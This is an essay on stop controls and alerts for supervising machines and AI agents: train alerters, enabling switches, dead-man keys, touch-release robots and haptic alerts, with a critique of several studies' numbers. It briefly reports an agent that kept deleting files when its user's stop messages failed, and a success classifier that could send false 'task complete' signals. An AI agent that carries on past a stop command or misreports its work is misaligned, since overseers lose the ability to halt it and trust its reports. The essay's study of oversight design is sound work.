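An alerter can show that a driver is awake, but not that the driver has noticed a red signal. Drivers might also come to press the reset button out of habit, much as many of Anthropic's testers clicked through approval prompts. Still, an alerter is valuable because it can stop a train whose driver does not respond at all. After a freight-train collision killed two crew members, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed a crew who had drunk alcohol on duty and failed to stay alert, and it listed the lack of an alerting device as a contributing factor.

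The US rule also requires a test before a train leaves its first terminal, in which someone lets the timer run out and checks that the brakes come on. An agent's software could run a similar test at the start of each session by withholding the user's signal and checking that the agent halts.

### Letting go and clenching

Industrial robots usually work behind fences or sensors that keep people away. But a programmer teaching a robot a new movement may have to stand next to the powered arm. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, describes two protections for this situation. The robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and the programmer has to hold an enabling switch, often built into the portable control unit.

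A switch that stops the robot only when released would fail if a frightened programmer squeezed it. The switch manufacturer IDEC points out that nobody can predict whether a startled person will let go or clench. According to a note in an older edition of the US robot standard, quoted in *Operation of enabling switches*, tests have shown both reactions. Robot makers therefore use a switch with three positions.

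| Position | What the hand does | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lets go | Cannot move |
| 2 | Presses lightly, to the middle | Can move |
| 3 | Squeezes all the way | Cannot move |

When a clenched hand relaxes, the switch passes back through the middle position. If that let the robot move again, the programmer could restart it by loosening their grip. *Principles of testing and certification for electromechanical enabling switches and enabling devices* (2016), from the German testing body DGUV Test, therefore requires the programmer to release the switch completely and press it again. Even then, the switch only permits movement, and a separate command has to start it.

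The robot keeps moving briefly after the hand moves. DGUV Test allows the safety contacts in the switch's controller up to 200 milliseconds to open. At the maximum speed for teaching, an arm travels 50 millimetres in that time, then travels further while braking. The current international standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance.

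ISO treats the emergency stop and the enabling function in separate clauses, and a robot normally has both. DGUV Test forbids red enabling switches because people might mistake them for an emergency stop. Some enabling switches lock in the third position after a squeeze, and their manuals must state that the switch does not replace an emergency stop. One reason to have both is that only the person holding the enabling switch can let go of it, but a colleague who sees the danger first can press an emergency-stop button.

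In one of OSHA's examples of robot accidents, a robot moved unexpectedly and struck a worker during programming. OSHA lists a control unit without an enabling switch as a possible cause.

### Tape, coins and slipped fingers

Holding a switch for an hour is tiring, and every slip of the hand interrupts the work, so people have a reason to defeat the switch. DGUV Test expects them to try with everyday items such as adhesive tape, twine, wire and coins.

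Tape can hold a two-position switch down indefinitely. A three-position switch is harder to defeat, because the tape has to hold it in the middle, and pulling the tape too tight stops the robot. But if the tape does hold it there, the robot keeps moving after the programmer lets go. If the switch is also wedged so that it can't go down any further, clenching it won't stop the robot either. The programmer then has to rely on the speed limit and on reaching an emergency stop in time.

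Manufacturers can recess the switch or put a collar around it, but DGUV Test acknowledges that such measures can make a switch awkward to use, which limits their usefulness. It also suggests having the controller require a new press for each work cycle or after a set time. That would catch even a neatly taped switch, for the same reason that a weight on a train pedal fails when the driver has to release the pedal every minute.

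Accidental release causes the opposite problem. When a programmer's grip slips, the robot stops unnecessarily, which usually wastes a few seconds. That delay is acceptable if a missed stop could crush someone's hand. In other systems, such as a car in traffic, a sudden stop can itself be dangerous. Releasing a held control on such a system would need to bring it to a safe state. An agent that updates customer records, for example, might have to finish or undo the current update before stopping. Frequent accidental stops are also likely to make people tape the control down.

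A dead-man control for a software agent could have the user hold down a key while the agent deletes files. Before each deletion, the software would check that it was still receiving the signal from the key. Releasing the key or losing the connection would therefore stop the agent, whereas Yue's agent carried on when her stop messages failed. The user could not write a report while holding the key, so this control would suit a short, risky operation better than an hour of background work. The user could also defeat it by wedging the key down with a coin.

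### A rover that stops when the finger lifts

*Mathematical Formalization of Zero-Distance Interaction* (Ivanov, Stošić and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a small four-wheeled robot that a person drives from a touchscreen over Bluetooth. The operator keeps a finger on the screen to drive, and the robot stops when the finger lifts, which Ivanov and colleagues call "touch-release". They claim that it cuts the operator's total response time by 57%, from about 1,040 milliseconds with an ordinary stop button to about 450.

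The argument rests on Fitts's law, which predicts how long people take to move a hand or pointer to a target:

*MT = a + b log₂(D/W + 1).*

MT is the movement time, D is the distance to the target and W is its width. The logarithm is called the index of difficulty and is measured in bits. Researchers find a and b by timing people as they aim at targets of different sizes and distances, then fitting a line to the results.

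Ivanov and colleagues set a at 50 milliseconds, b at 100 milliseconds per bit and the difficulty of reaching a stop button at 4 bits. The predicted reach time is therefore

*50 + 100 × 4 = 450 milliseconds.*

With touch-release, the finger is already on the control, so the calculation sets D to zero. The logarithmic term becomes the logarithm of 1, which is zero, leaving only a, or 50 milliseconds. By this estimate, touch-release saves the operator 400 milliseconds of movement.

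The size of the saving depends on how bad the button is. A difficulty of 4 bits means that the button is 15 times as far away as it is wide, such as a 1-centimetre button 15 centimetres from the finger. That is about the length of a phone. If the button were 2 centimetres wide and 6 centimetres away, the difficulty would be 2 bits and the predicted reach time 250 milliseconds. A larger, closer button would therefore bring half of the saving without any change to how the robot is driven. (The preprint also gives a version of the formula with 2D instead of D, in which 4 bits means a distance of 7.5 widths.)

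### Do the numbers support the claim?

The preprint breaks each total down into parts, but the parts do not add up to the totals.

| Part of the response | Stop button | Touch-release |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving and deciding | 330 ms | 250 ms |
| Moving | 450 ms | 50 ms |
| Bluetooth delay | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Sum of these parts | 880 ms | 400 ms |
| Total in the preprint | about 1,040 ms | about 450 ms |

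The totals include an unexplained 160 milliseconds for the button and 50 for touch-release. Counting the constant a twice would explain the 50 milliseconds for touch-release, but would leave 110 of the button's 160 unexplained. Removing the unexplained time hardly changes the percentage, since a fall from 880 to 400 milliseconds is still 55%.

The 80 milliseconds saved on perceiving and deciding are more doubtful. Ivanov and colleagues attribute them to the operator letting go instinctively instead of searching for a control, but elsewhere they write that the perceptual and cognitive parts remain unaffected. If that is right, touch-release takes 480 milliseconds and the saving drops to 45%. A faster decision is plausible because an operator who can only let go has fewer responses to choose from, but the preprint does not report measuring it.

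The more serious problem is that Ivanov and colleagues calculated the 450 milliseconds for the stop button from constants they had chosen. They report no runs in which operators drove the same robot with an ordinary stop button. One of their graphs includes an "empirical" point at 3.8 bits and 430 milliseconds, which is exactly what the formula gives. They acknowledge that the model is "partially idealized" and uses representative values instead of a full fit to data.

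The touch-release robot study covered 1,090 metres of driving and more than 500 braking events, but the number of drivers is not reported. The logs record how long each touch lasted, from when the finger landed to when it lifted. If a rock comes into view 5 seconds into a touch, an operator who lets go 0.4 seconds later produces an entry of 5.4 seconds, and one who takes 2 seconds produces an entry of 7 seconds. Neither entry shows when the rock appeared, so the response time can't be worked out from the log.

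The meaning of some entries is also unclear. A table lists the longest, 81.3 seconds, as driving, but the text describes it as standing still. Ivanov and colleagues report that the shortest entries grew from 101 milliseconds early in the run to 419 milliseconds near the end, and call this undeniable evidence that the operator was mentally exhausted. The operator might equally have made longer touches because the terrain was different or because short touches were no longer useful.

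The robot never hit anything in those 1,090 metres, but this is little evidence of how well touch-release works, because the robot also had a laser barrier that stopped it automatically when an obstacle came too close.

Much of the preprint is a mathematical proof that movement time approaches the constant a as distance approaches zero, and is shortest at zero. This is true of the formula for any user. But Fitts's law describes aimed movement, in which people slow down to hit small or distant targets, and lifting a finger has no target. The constant a comes from extending a line fitted to aimed movements, so it need not equal the time a person takes to lift a finger.

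Letting go is probably faster than reaching for a button, but the preprint can't show by how much. To find out, researchers could have the same operators drive with each control, in random order, and make obstacles appear at unpredictable times. They would measure the time from when the obstacle appears on the video until the wheels stop. They should also count how often the robot stops because an operator's finger slipped.

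### Can the operator watch only the video?

Ivanov and colleagues also claim that operators can give "100% of their attention" to the robot's video because they do not have to look at the control. If true, this might matter more than the 400 milliseconds, because an operator who looks down to find a stop button can miss what happens on the video.

The claim is partly plausible, because in Wickens's scheme holding a finger in place uses different resources from watching a video. But the operator also has to steer, and a flat touchscreen has no edges to feel between controls, so the operator may look down before turning. The screen also displays sensor readings, and reading them takes the same focal vision as watching the video.

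The preprint reports no eye tracking and no second task, so it has no evidence on how the operator's attention was divided. An eye tracker could count how often operators look at the controls with each design. A second task would show whether touch-release leaves them with attention to spare. Keeping a finger down to drive might itself take some attention, because the operator has to remember not to let go.

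### Several seconds before anyone says "stop"

In the preprint's figures, perceiving the obstacle and deciding to stop take at most 0.33 seconds, so half a second of movement seems long by comparison. People took far longer to stop a robot in an experiment where they had to work out whether it was making a mistake.

In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) had 33 people give spoken instructions to a robot with two arms and a screen for a face. A typical instruction was to put the purple can on the red plate. The researchers had set up the robot to sometimes pick up the wrong object (a first-step error) or put the right object on the wrong plate (a second-step error). Participants had to watch and say "stop" if they noticed an error.

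Each participant did three trials with each of two displays. One trial was correct, one had an error in the first step, and one had an error in the second. With the ordinary display, the robot's cartoon eyes turned towards whatever it was attending to. With "Mirror Eyes", the pupils also showed a picture of that object or place, like a reflection. Nobody told the participants what the eyes were for.

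| Error | Mean stop time, ordinary eyes (SD) | Mean stop time, Mirror Eyes (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| First step: wrong object | 5.52 s (2.77) | 4.66 s (1.85) |
| Second step: wrong plate | 15.76 s (1.31) | 14.58 s (2.90) |

Across both kinds of error, people stopped the robot significantly earlier with Mirror Eyes (p < 0.05).

The clock started when the robot's software began to carry out the instruction, before any error was visible, so these times are not reaction times. Times for second-step errors were about 15 seconds because the robot first had to pick up the object. The clock ended when the participant said "stop", but the robot then put down anything it was holding before halting. A measure of intervention time would therefore start and end later.

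The fastest participants' times give a rough idea of how long recognition took. With either display, the fastest participant stopped the first-step error after about 2.4 seconds, so the error was visible by then unless they were guessing. The average participant took another 3.1 seconds with ordinary eyes and 2.3 with Mirror Eyes. All the participants had nothing else to do and knew that the robot might make mistakes.

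Much of the delay seems to have come from participants deciding whether to speak up. Krüger and colleagues observed that most participants with Mirror Eyes appeared to notice early that the robot was looking at the wrong plate, but waited for the arm to move before saying anything. Waiting was reasonable, since a robot may look at a plate without then using it. The researchers did not record when each participant first suspected an error, so the early noticing is only their impression.

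A few people did not wait, and one stopped a second-step error after only 4.29 seconds. Krüger and colleagues note that some participants stopped the robot around 10 seconds earlier with Mirror Eyes than people did with ordinary eyes. Four such people out of 33 would account for the whole 1.18-second difference between the averages. The display may therefore have helped a few people a lot and most people very little with this kind of error. The researchers expect more people to stop early once they are used to the robot, but the experiment lasted only about 15 minutes per person.

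### When does half a second matter?

If a faster control had saved every participant 0.4 seconds, the average stop for a first-step error with ordinary eyes would have come after 5.12 seconds instead of 5.52. Mirror Eyes saved about twice as much without changing the control. A dead-man control might have saved less than 0.4 seconds, because a spoken "stop" involves no reaching either. The saving matters even less for someone who looks at an agent only every 30 seconds, as in the shared-folder example.

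A programmer beside a robot arm, by contrast, has the arm in full view and can easily recognise an unexpected lunge, but may have well under a second to stop it. At 250 millimetres per second, the arm moves 10 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, which can be enough to crush a hand. A rover driver who sees a rock appear directly ahead may be in a similar position, depending on the rover's speed.

A held control might also help people decide sooner. Participants in the Mirror Eyes experiment waited for proof before they spoke, perhaps because saying "stop" felt like ending the task or accusing the robot of a mistake. Releasing a button for a second and pressing it again is less drastic, so people might do it as soon as they had a doubt. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a button that pauses the robot when released and lets it carry on from the same point when pressed again.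 If people paused when the robot first glanced towards the wrong plate, the control would save several seconds on a second-step error, far more than the time it takes to move a hand. The researchers would also need to count how often people paused the robot when it was doing nothing wrong.

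## Controls and alerts that work without looking

With a held control, the user's hand is on the control from the start, but a person can't hold down a key while typing a report. The user in the shared-folder example needs an eyes-free control, one they can find and operate without looking.

Touch can carry a command from the person to the machine, as when a finger presses a stop key, or a warning from the machine to the person, as when a phone vibrates. Improving one does little to improve the other. For someone who only glances at an agent now and then, the warning matters far more, provided that something has detected the error.

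### How a hand finds a control

Someone reaching for a light switch in a dark bedroom first uses proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they move, to bring a hand to roughly the right part of the wall. The reach can be several centimetres off, because the fingertips can then find the switch by feeling its edge and shape. The switch's resistance and click show that it has moved.

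A control can also let a person feel its current setting. *Increasing Input Accuracy of Embodied Devices via Electrical Muscle Stimulation* (Chien, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft's throttle levers. Notches mark certain settings, and the end of the slot marks the limit. On Boeing aircraft the levers also move while the autopilot is flying, so a pilot with a hand on them can both set the power and feel it change without looking down. The motorised sliders on some sound-mixing desks work the same way.

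A flat touchscreen removes most of these cues. Proprioception still brings the finger to about the right place, but there is no edge to feel. Users can't rest a finger on the glass and search for the control either, because the screen may treat the first contact as a press. A menu can also change which function is in a given spot, which makes it hard to learn a position by habit.

Designers can restore some of the cues without adding hardware. A finger can follow a raised frame around a screen, so a stop area that fills one corner would be easier to find by touch than a small button in the middle. Most phones also have physical volume buttons, and an app could send the stop command when the user holds one down. The press would have to be long because a phone in a pocket gets squeezed. Summer Yue sent her failed stop messages from a phone and could have used such a button instead, but it would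 not have helped if the software had still not acted on the command.

### Buttons, touchscreens and car ratings

Drivers can use the brake pedal, the most important stop control in a car, without looking. The argument over touchscreens concerns other controls, such as those for the wipers and hazard lights, which some carmakers have moved to a screen.

An experiment that compares a knob with a touchscreen can measure how long the task takes, how long the driver looks away from the road, and how often the driver makes a mistake. The two controls can perform equally on one measure and differently on another. In an invented example, a driver at 100 km/h takes 4 seconds to change the temperature with either control, but looks away once for 0.6 seconds with the knob and three times for a second each with the touchscreen. While the driver is looking away, the car travels about 17 metres with the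 knob and 83 metres with the touchscreen.

Mistakes add to the difference. If one attempt in ten hits the wrong spot on the screen and the driver has to start again, the time spent looking away doubles from 3 to 6 seconds on those attempts, and the average rises to 3.3 seconds. A long task done by feel can also be safer than a short one that requires looking.

A car with a large screen often has deeper menus, as well as a flatter surface, than an older car with knobs. If drivers are slower in the car with the screen, the menus may be the cause, in which case a physical button that opened the same menus would not help much. To isolate the effect of touch, researchers would have to test the same drivers on the same function, reachable in one step on both kinds of control.

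Car ratings have begun to favour physical controls. Euro NCAP, a programme that tests new cars and rates them out of five stars, changed its scheme in January 2026. According to the European Transport Safety Council's article *Euro NCAP*, manufacturers must provide dedicated physical controls for core functions to earn a top rating, including the indicators, hazard lights, windscreen wipers, horn and emergency call.

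Essential physical buttons may not be a strict requirement for five stars. Autocar India's *Euro NCAP to penalise cars without essential physical buttons from 2026* reports that five stars are harder to get without them, but still possible. This fits Euro NCAP's scoring, which rates a car out of 100 in each of four areas and sets a minimum for each, so a car can lose points on one feature and still pass. The controls appear to count towards the Safe Driving area, because Euro NCAP's *General Vehicle Controls Test Procedure* (2025) belongs to it.

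Manufacturers can accept a lower score because the rating is not a law. ETSC's list also covers ordinary functions and includes no control for switching off automated driving, although a driver who takes over in a hurry may well need the horn or the hazard lights. The same scheme deals more directly with inattention by requiring continuous eye and head tracking for five stars and rewarding cars that stop safely when the driver doesn't respond.

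### Can a screen or a muscle supply the missing feeling?

Surface haptics changes what a finger feels as it moves across a touchscreen. In *Attracting Fingers with Waves*, Cai, Abbink and Wiertlewski (2025) applied sideways forces to the fingertip and tested them in a target-reaching task. Users who tried the method in several applications liked it, partly because it seemed easier to use.

A method like this could pull a finger towards a stop button that has no edges. But users can like a screen and still need to look at it, so a useful test would cover the screen or count glances. The force acts only once the finger is on the glass, so it might help with the last few centimetres, but users would still need proprioception to get that close.

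Chien and colleagues turned the wrist into a slider that needs no surface. Bending it one way or the other raises or lowers a setting, even in a pocket or in the dark. But the wrist does not stay where the user left it. Someone who sets the volume and then picks up a cup loses the setting, and the volume may jump when they return to the control.

Their remedy is electrical muscle stimulation, in which electrodes on the forearm make the muscles contract. The stimulation imitates a good physical slider in three ways. When the user starts, it moves the wrist to the current setting. When the setting changes, it causes a small twitch, like a notch. If the wrist goes past the end of the range, it pushes the wrist back.

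To test this, an experimenter tilted the wrists of 12 blindfolded people to one position and then another. The participants took off their blindfolds for a 30-second typing test, then put them back on and tried to reproduce both positions. Their total error was 40.91% lower with all three kinds of stimulation than with none.

| | Error, first position | Error, both positions |
|---|---|---|
| No stimulation | 19.60° | 34.61° |
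| Only moving the wrist to the last setting | 9.82° | not significantly better |
| All three kinds | 9.29° | 20.45° |

The figures in the last column, which Chien and colleagues describe as averages, are probably sums. If 34.61 were an average, the error on the second position would be almost 50 degrees. No position was more than 45 degrees from straight, so keeping the wrist straight would have produced a smaller error. If the figures are sums, the error on the second position fell from about 15 degrees to 11, which was not a significant difference.

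Most of the gain therefore came from the first position, and nearly all of it came from the device moving the wrist to the last setting. This is unsurprising because the device had put the wrist there. The experiment shows that a device can restore a lost position, but it is weak evidence that stimulation helps people feel their way more accurately.

The error without stimulation is more relevant to a stop control. The positions were 18 degrees apart, and after half a minute of typing people missed the first one by more than that on average, so a stop control should not depend on a remembered angle. It could use a movement that needs no accuracy, such as bending the wrist as far as it will go, but people also do that when they lean on a table. The experiment does not show how often a wrist control would start by accident, because the experimenter confirmed each starting gesture with a key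 press to keep false detections out of the data.

Muscle stimulation also has known drawbacks. Earlier research cited by Chien and colleagues found that it tingles, can distract people and makes them feel less in control of their movements. In an emergency, a device that pushes the wrist back into range could push against the movement meant to stop it. Participants in the study alternated between typing and using the slider, so it tested memory after an interruption more than divided attention.

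### Light, sound and vibration as alerts

Touch can also carry a warning, and the main question then is whether a busy person notices it. *Forefeel the Move* (Muehlhaus, Schmitz and Steimle, 2026) collects results from earlier studies of alerts worn by people who were walking, running or otherwise moving.

| Signal | Response time | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.9 to 76 s | 89.6 to 95.2% |
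| Sound | 1.6 to 1.9 s | more than 99.2% |
| Vibration | 1.3 to over 2.5 s | about 30% on the thigh, 98.4% on the finger |
| Poking | 1.6 to 2 s | 88.2 to 96.8% |
| Heat or cold | 3.0 to 14.9 s | 76 to 92% |

In the worst cases, people responded most slowly to light, probably because they were looking elsewhere. Sound worked well, although it would work less well in a noisy room. Where people feel a vibration seems to matter more than whether the alert is a vibration or a sound. They noticed nearly every buzz on a finger but missed most of those on the thigh, where many people carry a phone. The studies used different devices and tasks, so small differences between the rows mean little.

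These people were not driving, and a driver has to take control of the car after noticing a takeover request. Yoon, Kim and Ji tested requests that used light, sound and vibration, singly and in every combination. None of the seven kinds of request removed the extra delay caused by a phone conversation.

Combining signals should still help, because each can reach a person who misses the others. If a user notices a sound with probability *p* and a vibration with probability *q*, and the two are independent, the chance of noticing at least one is

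*1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).*

If a user has a 90% chance of noticing the sound and an 80% chance of noticing the vibration, and the two are independent, the chance of noticing at least one is 98%. Real signals are not fully independent, because a user who has left both the desk and the phone will miss both, and someone absorbed in a difficult sentence may ignore both. The true figure would then be between 90% and 98%.

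A second signal also makes false alarms more disruptive, because they are harder to ignore. Suppose an agent acts every 2 seconds and makes one error in 1,000 actions, and an automatic check flags 95% of errors but also 2% of harmless actions. In 1,000 actions, which take about 33 minutes, the user gets about 20 false alarms and at most one real one, so fewer than 5% of alerts are real.

If each alert takes 15 seconds to look into, the user loses about five minutes in every half hour. That is worthwhile if the error would take hours to repair. But an alert every minute and a half also trains people to dismiss alerts, as many of Anthropic's testers did with approval prompts. Adding a vibration to the sound doesn't change the share of alerts that are false, but if the check flagged only 0.1% of harmless actions, about half the alerts would be real.

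Designers could reserve the strongest signal for errors that the check detects with high confidence, and use a gentler one for doubtful cases. This works only if people can tell the signals apart while they are busy.

### A nudge that shows where the machine will move

Muehlhaus and colleagues tested how much meaning a signal felt through the body can convey. They used an elbow exoskeleton, a motorised frame that can bend or straighten the wearer's arm. An unexpected movement could hurt someone, so they had the device signal each movement by moving the arm slightly first.

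Twelve people wore the exoskeleton for an arm workout. It demonstrated an exercise, let them practise, and within 20 seconds signalled that it was about to take over again. Participants pressed a button as soon as they understood the signal, then answered questions about what it meant.

Some signals interrupted the arm with a quick back-and-forth movement. Others added a gentle push or pull to what the arm was already doing. In one task, the signal meant only that a movement was about to start. In another, it also showed the direction (bending or straightening), and in the last, it showed the direction and size (small or large) of the movement.

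| What the signal had to convey | Type of signal | Mean response | Noticed | Understood correctly | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to move | Interruption | 0.8 s | 100% | – | – |
| About to move | Push with the arm's movement | 1.3 s | 91.7% | – | – |
| About to move | Push against it | 1.2 s | 91.7% | – | – |
| Direction | Interruption | 1.6 s | 97.2% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Direction | Pull | 2.3 s | 100% | 77.8% | 50% |
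| Direction and size | Interruption | 2.3 s | 100% | 41.7% | 25% |
| Direction and size | Pull | 3.5 s | 86.1% | 83.3% | 25% |

Participants noticed almost every signal but often misread it. The interruption was faster and harder to understand, because it moved the arm both ways and participants had to work out which direction came first. The difference in understanding was significant for direction and size together, but not for direction alone.

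Averaged over the types of signal, responses took 1.1 seconds when there was one possible meaning, 1.9 with two and 2.9 with four. Each doubling of the number of meanings added about 0.9 seconds, which is close to the constant increase that the equation for choice reaction time predicts. Three averages are too few to confirm the equation, and the signals also differed in strength and length, but the pattern is a reason not to put too much into an alert.

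Participants did not have to stop the exoskeleton, so the study does not show whether they would have stopped a wrong movement in time. The response times do give designers a rough minimum for how long a device should wait between alert and movement. A device that signals the direction and size of a movement with a pull would have to wait well over 3.5 seconds, because people need that long on average just to understand the signal. People respond to the simple interruption in 0.8 seconds, and it may be enough, because someone holding a full cup needs to know that the arm is about to move but not by how much.

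The workout took little thought, and participants knew that a signal would come within seconds. One participant expected to miss the gentlest signal when busy. Muehlhaus and colleagues note that limb movement gave faster responses than most of the wearable alerts in earlier studies, but its advantage over sound is mostly only a few tenths of a second. An earphone would be simpler than an exoskeleton for someone with an agent running in another window.

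### Fewer glances at a robot arm on the Moon

Touch is useful partly because it leaves the eyes free, but some interfaces use the eyes as a control. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people each used two methods to move rocks with a simulated robot arm in virtual reality. With a joystick, they steered the arm the whole way. With gaze assistance, they looked at a rock, the display highlighted it, and they pressed a button to confirm. The arm then picked up the rock by itself, and they chose where to put it down in the same way.

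The button is needed because people look at many things they do not want to select, an old difficulty in gaze control called the Midas-touch problem. If looking alone gave the command, the arm would reach for every rock the operator looked at.

In two-thirds of the trials, participants also had to respond to spoken messages, which came every 8 to 15 seconds. They could press either button for a routine "connection test", but emergency messages required one button for high temperature and the other for low oxygen.

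| | Joystick | Gaze and button |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded time per rock | 47.65 s | 18.43 s |
| Gaze shifts between the rock, gripper and platform | 49.98 per minute | 27.73 per minute |
| Share of gaze on the gripper | 32% | 8% |
| Share of gaze on the platform | 20% | 39% |
| Response to a routine message | 1.42 s | 1.42 s |
| Response to an emergency message | 1.67 s | 1.54 s |
| Rocks placed correctly in a small target area | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |

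Participants responded to the messages about as quickly and accurately with either method, so performance on the monitoring task did not get worse. They responded to emergencies 0.13 seconds faster with gaze assistance, but this difference could be due to chance.

Emergency messages slowed the work on the rocks less with gaze assistance than with the joystick. When any spot on the platform was acceptable, the messages made participants 20.2% slower with the joystick and 7.1% slower with gaze assistance. With a small target area, the figures were 2.7% and 1.2%. None of the separate comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests, but the overall difference was (p = 0.02).

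He and colleagues think this may be because the two tasks compete less when the robot does the steering. Another reason is that the arm keeps moving under gaze assistance when the operator pauses to think about oxygen, whereas with a joystick the rock stops moving forward. The same distraction therefore causes less delay, whether or not the operator has attention to spare.

The experiment did not test whether participants caught the robot making a mistake, so it can't show whether fewer gaze shifts meant better supervision. Someone who shifts their gaze less may be watching calmly, or may have stopped checking. The share of time spent looking at the gripper fell from 32% to 8%. That drop would be sensible if the arm never went wrong, but if it sometimes reached for the wrong rock, operators might miss the error because they would be looking at the gripper only a quarter as much.

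The gaze data are also hard to interpret because participants had to look at the platform to choose a place on it. Some of their extra gaze there was therefore used to give commands rather than to monitor.

With the small target area, misplaced rocks rose from 9 to 18 when the robot did the placing, and the average error rose from 2.43 to 4.12 centimetres. With the joystick, operators could see the rock drifting off target and correct it before letting go. For this last stage, He and colleagues suggest handing control back to the operator.

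The recorded times aren't fully comparable because the clock started at different points. With the joystick, it started at the operator's first movement, but with gaze assistance it started only once the arm had reached its waiting position. The 18.43 seconds therefore leave out any time the arm spent getting there. The 29-second gap is large enough that including this time probably wouldn't change which method was faster.

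A stop control based on gaze would work only if the user were already looking at the right thing. The sound-based messages also left the eyes free. If participants had been reading a second screen, they would have had to divide their attention between it and the gripper, and the results could have been very different. To test supervision, researchers could occasionally send the arm toward an unselected rock and time how long people take to stop it while they read.

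### A ring that vibrates when the agent has finished

In *AI at your Fingertips*, Zhao, Amores and colleagues (2026) built a ring for using software agents without a screen. The wearer presses a pad with the thumb, speaks an instruction and lets go, and an agent carries out the task. Three short clicks on the finger mean the agent succeeded, and four long buzzes mean it failed.

Eleven people tried the ring with three kinds of task. The simplest was to email themselves a summary of meeting notes. A harder one was to look up hiking trails, make a poll and send it to friends, and the hardest was to analyse share prices and make a presentation. They did some of this while pretending to walk or drive. After each task they rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that the agent had received the instruction and carried it out correctly.

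| Confidence with vibration only | Simple task | Moderate task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent received the instruction | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| The agent did the task correctly | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

One participant could tell that the ring had received the instruction, but could not tell the final buzz from an earlier buzz. Another could not tell the patterns apart at all during the simulated driving. As with the exoskeleton, people felt the signal but were unsure of its meaning. The prototype's vibration motor contributed to the confusion, and Zhao and colleagues fitted a later version with a part that produces sharper patterns.

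Participants' confidence that the task was done correctly rose by about 2 points on average when spoken updates accompanied the ring's vibrations. Everyone tried vibration alone first, then heard the speech on a replay of the same task, so some of the rise may come from going through the task twice. But when driving, one participant did not want to hear about every tool the agent used. Zhao and colleagues suggest short messages for success and longer ones for failure.

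Feedback can also make people more confident when they are wrong. The Microsoft display did this for errors people had missed, and a voice that announces "task complete" could too. In the ring's system, a language model reads the record of the agent's work and decides whether to send three clicks or four buzzes. If the agent emails the wrong person and the model classifies this as a success, the wearer feels three clicks. The error is still a silent failure, but the wearer now has a false signal of success, like the green "OK" light in the 1993 flight simulation.

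The ring was designed for handing over tasks, and its sequence of pressing, speaking, letting go and waiting has no step for stopping the agent. Letting go of the pad sends the instruction rather than stopping the agent, as releasing a dead-man control would. A wearer could presumably press again and say "stop", but the software that checks instructions and supervises the agent adds 4 to 10 seconds. If the stop command took the same route, an agent that deletes a file every 2 seconds would delete two to five more files. A double tap sent straight to the software running the agent, without a language model in between, would avoid most of that delay.

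A ring like this could be tested in an experiment based on the user with the shared folder. Participants would write a report while an agent worked in the background and occasionally began to delete the wrong files. Half would stop the agent with an on-screen button and half by tapping the ring. In each group, the ring would warn half the participants of the error. The researchers would measure the time from the first wrong deletion to the last, count needless stops, and include some false warnings. If the simple model of intervention is right, the tap will make little difference to people who get no warning, because they will still be looking at their report. Among people who are warned, it could determine how many files are lost.
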